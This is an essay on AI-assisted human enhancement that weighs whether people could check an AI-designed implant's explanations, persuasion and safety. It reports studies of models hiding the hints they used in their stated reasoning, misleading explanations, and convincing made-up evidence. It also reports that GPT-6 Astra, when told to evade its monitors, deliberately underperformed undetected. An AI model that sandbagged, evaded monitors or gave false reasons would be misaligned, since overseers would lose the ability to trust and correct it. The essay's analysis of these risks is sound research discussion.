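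AI researchers have proposed a similar ladder for training machines. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *iterated amplification*, in which a human breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives them to several copies of an AI and combines the answers. Researchers train the AI to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with copies of the improved AI. At each point, the human and the copies together should be "modestly smarter" than the AI on its own. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the human and the copies also inspect the AI whenever training changes it.

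In that scheme, the overseer is always more capable than the system it oversees, whereas in staged uplift, people have to approve a change that will make someone more capable than they are. A large group might compensate for this, since a hundred people who work on a design for a year may find faults that one slightly cleverer person would miss. But this assumes, as iterated amplification does, that people can split a hard problem into parts they can solve. Christiano and colleagues tried their method on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, and used a simple program in place of the human. They acknowledge that these tests don't show whether people can split up real problems.

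### Explanations that leave out the reason

Anyone considering an enhancement would presumably ask the AI why it chose that design. The answer would help only if it gave the real reasons. Many current language models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and researchers have tested whether these steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In a typical test, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, a full account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

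When models explain their reasoning, they often leave out a hint that they used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In one example, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value that would produce 4.

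Other models did better in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which ran similar tests on 12 models that anyone can download and found that they acknowledged influential hints between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. A model's developer or training method predicted its score better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a user who read only the answer would usually miss them. The exact rates are uncertain, because different ways of scoring the same replies gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also mention a warning that hint tests can understate how faithful models are.

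An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions in similar cases. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

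score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models in the study scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped the observer more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

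But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observers that Mayne and colleagues used. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Nobody could have told from the first explanation alone that the principle didn't guide the choice.

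People could use this kind of test on an AI that designed enhancements. They could ask it to explain its plan for one patient, use the explanation to predict what it would recommend for others, and check whether they were right. This would reveal some false explanations, although people would have to think of the right patients to ask about. An AI could also pass if its false reasons were consistent with its recommendations.

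Models' reasoning may become harder to read. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. More capable models can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but that its reasoning is harder to monitor. In some tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model deliberately performed badly without being detected. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of a network repeatedly before the model writes anything. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until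 people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

Researchers are also trying to make models' accounts of their reasoning more accurate. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a method that measures how well a model's stated reasoning matches its internal computation and rewards the model for a closer match. In one task, the model learned to change how it reported its reasoning. The method is limited by the accuracy of the tools that measure the internal computation. Those tools would have to work on a superintelligence before anyone could rely on its account of a brain design.

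### When the AI argues better than people do

The harm from a false explanation depends largely on whether people can recognise it as false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that when researchers trained a model on human feedback, its made-up evidence became more convincing to human evaluators. Asking a second AI may not solve this, because *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models' explanations of wrong answers could convince both people and AI evaluators.

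Newer models are more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and had three weeks' notice. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

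The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost this advantage only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, around 37 per conversation compared with 12 under those limits.

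People's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. False claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. Someone who feels well informed after a conversation about a brain implant might therefore be unable to tell whether she has been.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and people would probably think harder about surgery and talk to their families first. But if someone agrees to an irreversible operation soon after the conversation, it doesn't help her much that the effect fades months later.

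This suggests waiting several months between the AI's explanation of an enhancement and the operation, then asking again for the patient's consent before operating. It also suggests limiting how fast and how much the AI writes. An AI under those limits would still be as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, so the patient should also hear from someone paid to argue against the operation.

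### Devices that write to the brain

Someone who talks to a chatbot can close the laptop, ask a friend or wait a day before deciding. If an implant could change her mood or wishes directly, she might no longer want to do any of these. No current implant can install a belief, but changing what someone wants may be much easier than giving her knowledge, because it doesn't require knowing how her brain stores ideas.

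Some drugs already accidentally change what people want. Dopamine agonists are meant to help people with Parkinson's disease move. In a 2010 study of 3,090 people with the disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that about 17 per cent of those taking these drugs had an impulse-control disorder, such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with about 7 per cent of those who were not. The study was not a randomised trial, but doctors often see these compulsions fade when they reduce the dose. An AI that was trying to change people's wishes could presumably do so far more precisely.

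An implant with software also gives power to whoever can update it. In 2017 the maker of about 465,000 pacemakers had to offer a security update because a nearby attacker could have changed their settings. The most worrying attacker on an AI-designed implant might be the AI itself, which would know about any weakness it had left in the design. Even if it never used one, it would still have power over the person with the implant, like Pettit's doorkeeper, who could close any door.

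Engineers could reduce the danger with simple hardware. A fixed circuit could cap the strength of stimulation whatever the software did, and an external switch could turn the implant off. The implant could accept updates only in a clinic, after independent engineers had examined them. But these measures can't distinguish a harmful signal from a useful one of the same strength, and a person who relied on the implant for her job might be afraid to switch it off. Added brain tissue or edited genes would be safer from hackers, but harder to reverse if something went wrong.

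UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is the first global standard for such devices. UNESCO's member states adopted it in Samarkand, and it entered into force on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025). It covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, but Inside Privacy notes that it isn't legally binding. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) says it includes protections for neural data and other information that could reveal someone's mental state, and lists surveillance, coercion and military use among the risks. It also deals with consent, children and use outside clinics, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of neurotechnology*.

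CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the Recommendation calls for clearer oversight of products that can influence behaviour or encourage dependency, and for evaluations based on evidence. That is sensible for a headset sold by an ordinary company, because regulators can hire scientists who understand it as well as its makers do. But they might not find any scientists who understand an implant as well as the superintelligence that designed it.

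### Good motives at the start

One argument for enhancing humans is that they already care about other people. Bostrom uses *augmentation* to mean starting with a system that has acceptable motives and making it more intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise it as adding AI to a "benign" system such as the human brain. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't, because even the cleverest people have the same basic concern for others.

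They apply this argument only to modest enhancement, in which researchers would not have to keep their minds stable while growing millions of times larger. Enhancing people enough to follow a superintelligence's reasoning might require much bigger changes, which the argument supports less.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that human values may not be safe even if nobody tampers with them. Values formed in familiar conditions may lead people to bad or nearly random judgments in very unfamiliar ones. He warns that an AI could give people power faster than they develop the moral sense to use it. In trying to help, it might also find options they can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing.

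Everyday life gives his worry some support. People are often considerate partly because they need help from their colleagues and neighbours, or may need it one day. Someone who could do everything alone would lose that reason, and might only then discover how much of her kindness had depended on it. So starting with good people doesn't guarantee that they will stay good, even if the enhancement does exactly what its designer promised.

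Preventing all change in values would also be a mistake. People who learn more about how animals suffer sometimes stop eating them, and few would call that damage. If slave owners in 1750 could have vetoed any enhancement that might turn them against slavery, many would have. It seems reasonable to accept changes that come from learning facts and hearing arguments, and to be suspicious of changes that a device causes directly. But an enhancement that helped someone understand arguments better could change their values in both ways.

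Asking people after an enhancement whether they approve of it is not enough, since someone with new values will usually approve of them. If the enhancement is a device that doctors can switch off, they can ask the earlier self too. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whose brain stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. Without it he was competent to decide but could hardly move. His doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted. While the stimulator was not affecting his mind, he chose to have it back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Nobody could consult the earlier self of a person whose enhancement had permanently rebuilt her brain.

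### Whether the same person survives

Some philosophers doubt that the person who volunteered would still exist afterwards to approve or object. Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who try to merge with AI may end their own lives without realising it. Many supporters of merging think a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in a computer as well as in a brain. Schneider replies that radical enhancement changes the pattern, so these supporters need to say how much it can change before the original person is gone. Also, if a computer copied someone's pattern while her brain was still alive, the copy and the original would both have the pattern, but they couldn't both be her.

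The best reply is that everyone's pattern changes a great deal anyway. A woman of forty has few of the memories and opinions she had at six, but nobody thinks the six-year-old died. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character over time, rather than strict identity. A slow enhancement could preserve that continuity about as well as growing up does.

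This reply works better for some methods than for others. An interface that leaves the brain intact, or a few extra IQ points, seems no more threatening than a university degree. Scanning a brain and destroying it is much harder to defend. No experiment could settle whether the person survives, since a perfect copy would remember volunteering and insist that it had survived. People who are unsure would have good reason to prefer methods that add to a living brain gradually.

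Truthdig's opinion article *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that people who became digital would belong to a new species, so Altman's plan to save humanity by merging with AI would mean its extinction. But if Parfit is right, a biological species could end while all its members lived on. The article is more persuasive when it points out that many people would refuse to become digital, and that the owners of the technology might not offer it to most of the others.

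### Who goes first

Staged uplift requires some people to be enhanced before everyone else. They would take the greatest medical risk, but if the enhancement worked, they would have a lead and could use it to design their own next step. Suppose one volunteer became 10 per cent more capable every month while others improved by 5 per cent. After five years she would be about 16 times as capable as the others. Ability doesn't grow by neat percentages, but a small difference in pace can become a large gap in ability if people use each improvement to get the next.

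Letting everyone grow at their own pace would not prevent this, because someone's pace would be "really really fast", as Zubon noted in a comment on *Amputation of Destiny*. Zubon also thought it odd to tell someone she couldn't become cleverer because other people weren't ready. Yudkowsky answered that her choice affects theirs, because to keep up with her they may have to grow faster than they want. This is a good reason for a common limit, whatever one thinks of his proposals for enforcing it.

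Another commenter pointed out that slowing down some people's experience of time, as he suggested, would leave people who lived at different speeds hardly able to talk to each other, and that anyone who wanted an advantage might alter herself to prefer a faster pace. The same commenter considered letting everyone rise to a shared standard that kept going up. This would keep anyone from falling behind, but people could stand out only through luck or existing fame. That limit seems acceptable, because people with equal intelligence still differ in what they care about and choose to practise.

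A less rigid rule would let volunteers go one step ahead, but they couldn't take another until everyone else had been offered the last one. Different people could go first each time, so that no group kept the lead. People who refused an offer would not hold up the rest. The rule would give the rich a strong reason to help pay for offering each step to everyone else, since their own next step would have to wait for that. UNESCO's Recommendation asks governments for fair access to neurotechnology that treats illness, and the rule would extend that principle to healthy people.

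Enhancing everyone could be extremely slow. At 20 million implants a year, roughly the worldwide rate of cataract surgery, surgeons would need 400 years to reach eight billion people. A superintelligence with robot surgeons might do it much faster, and a drug would be easier to distribute than an implant. But every country would be tempted to secretly enhance its own scientists or soldiers two steps beyond everyone else. Inspectors would have to recognise an enhancement more advanced than any they had seen, and they might have to ask an AI what to look for.
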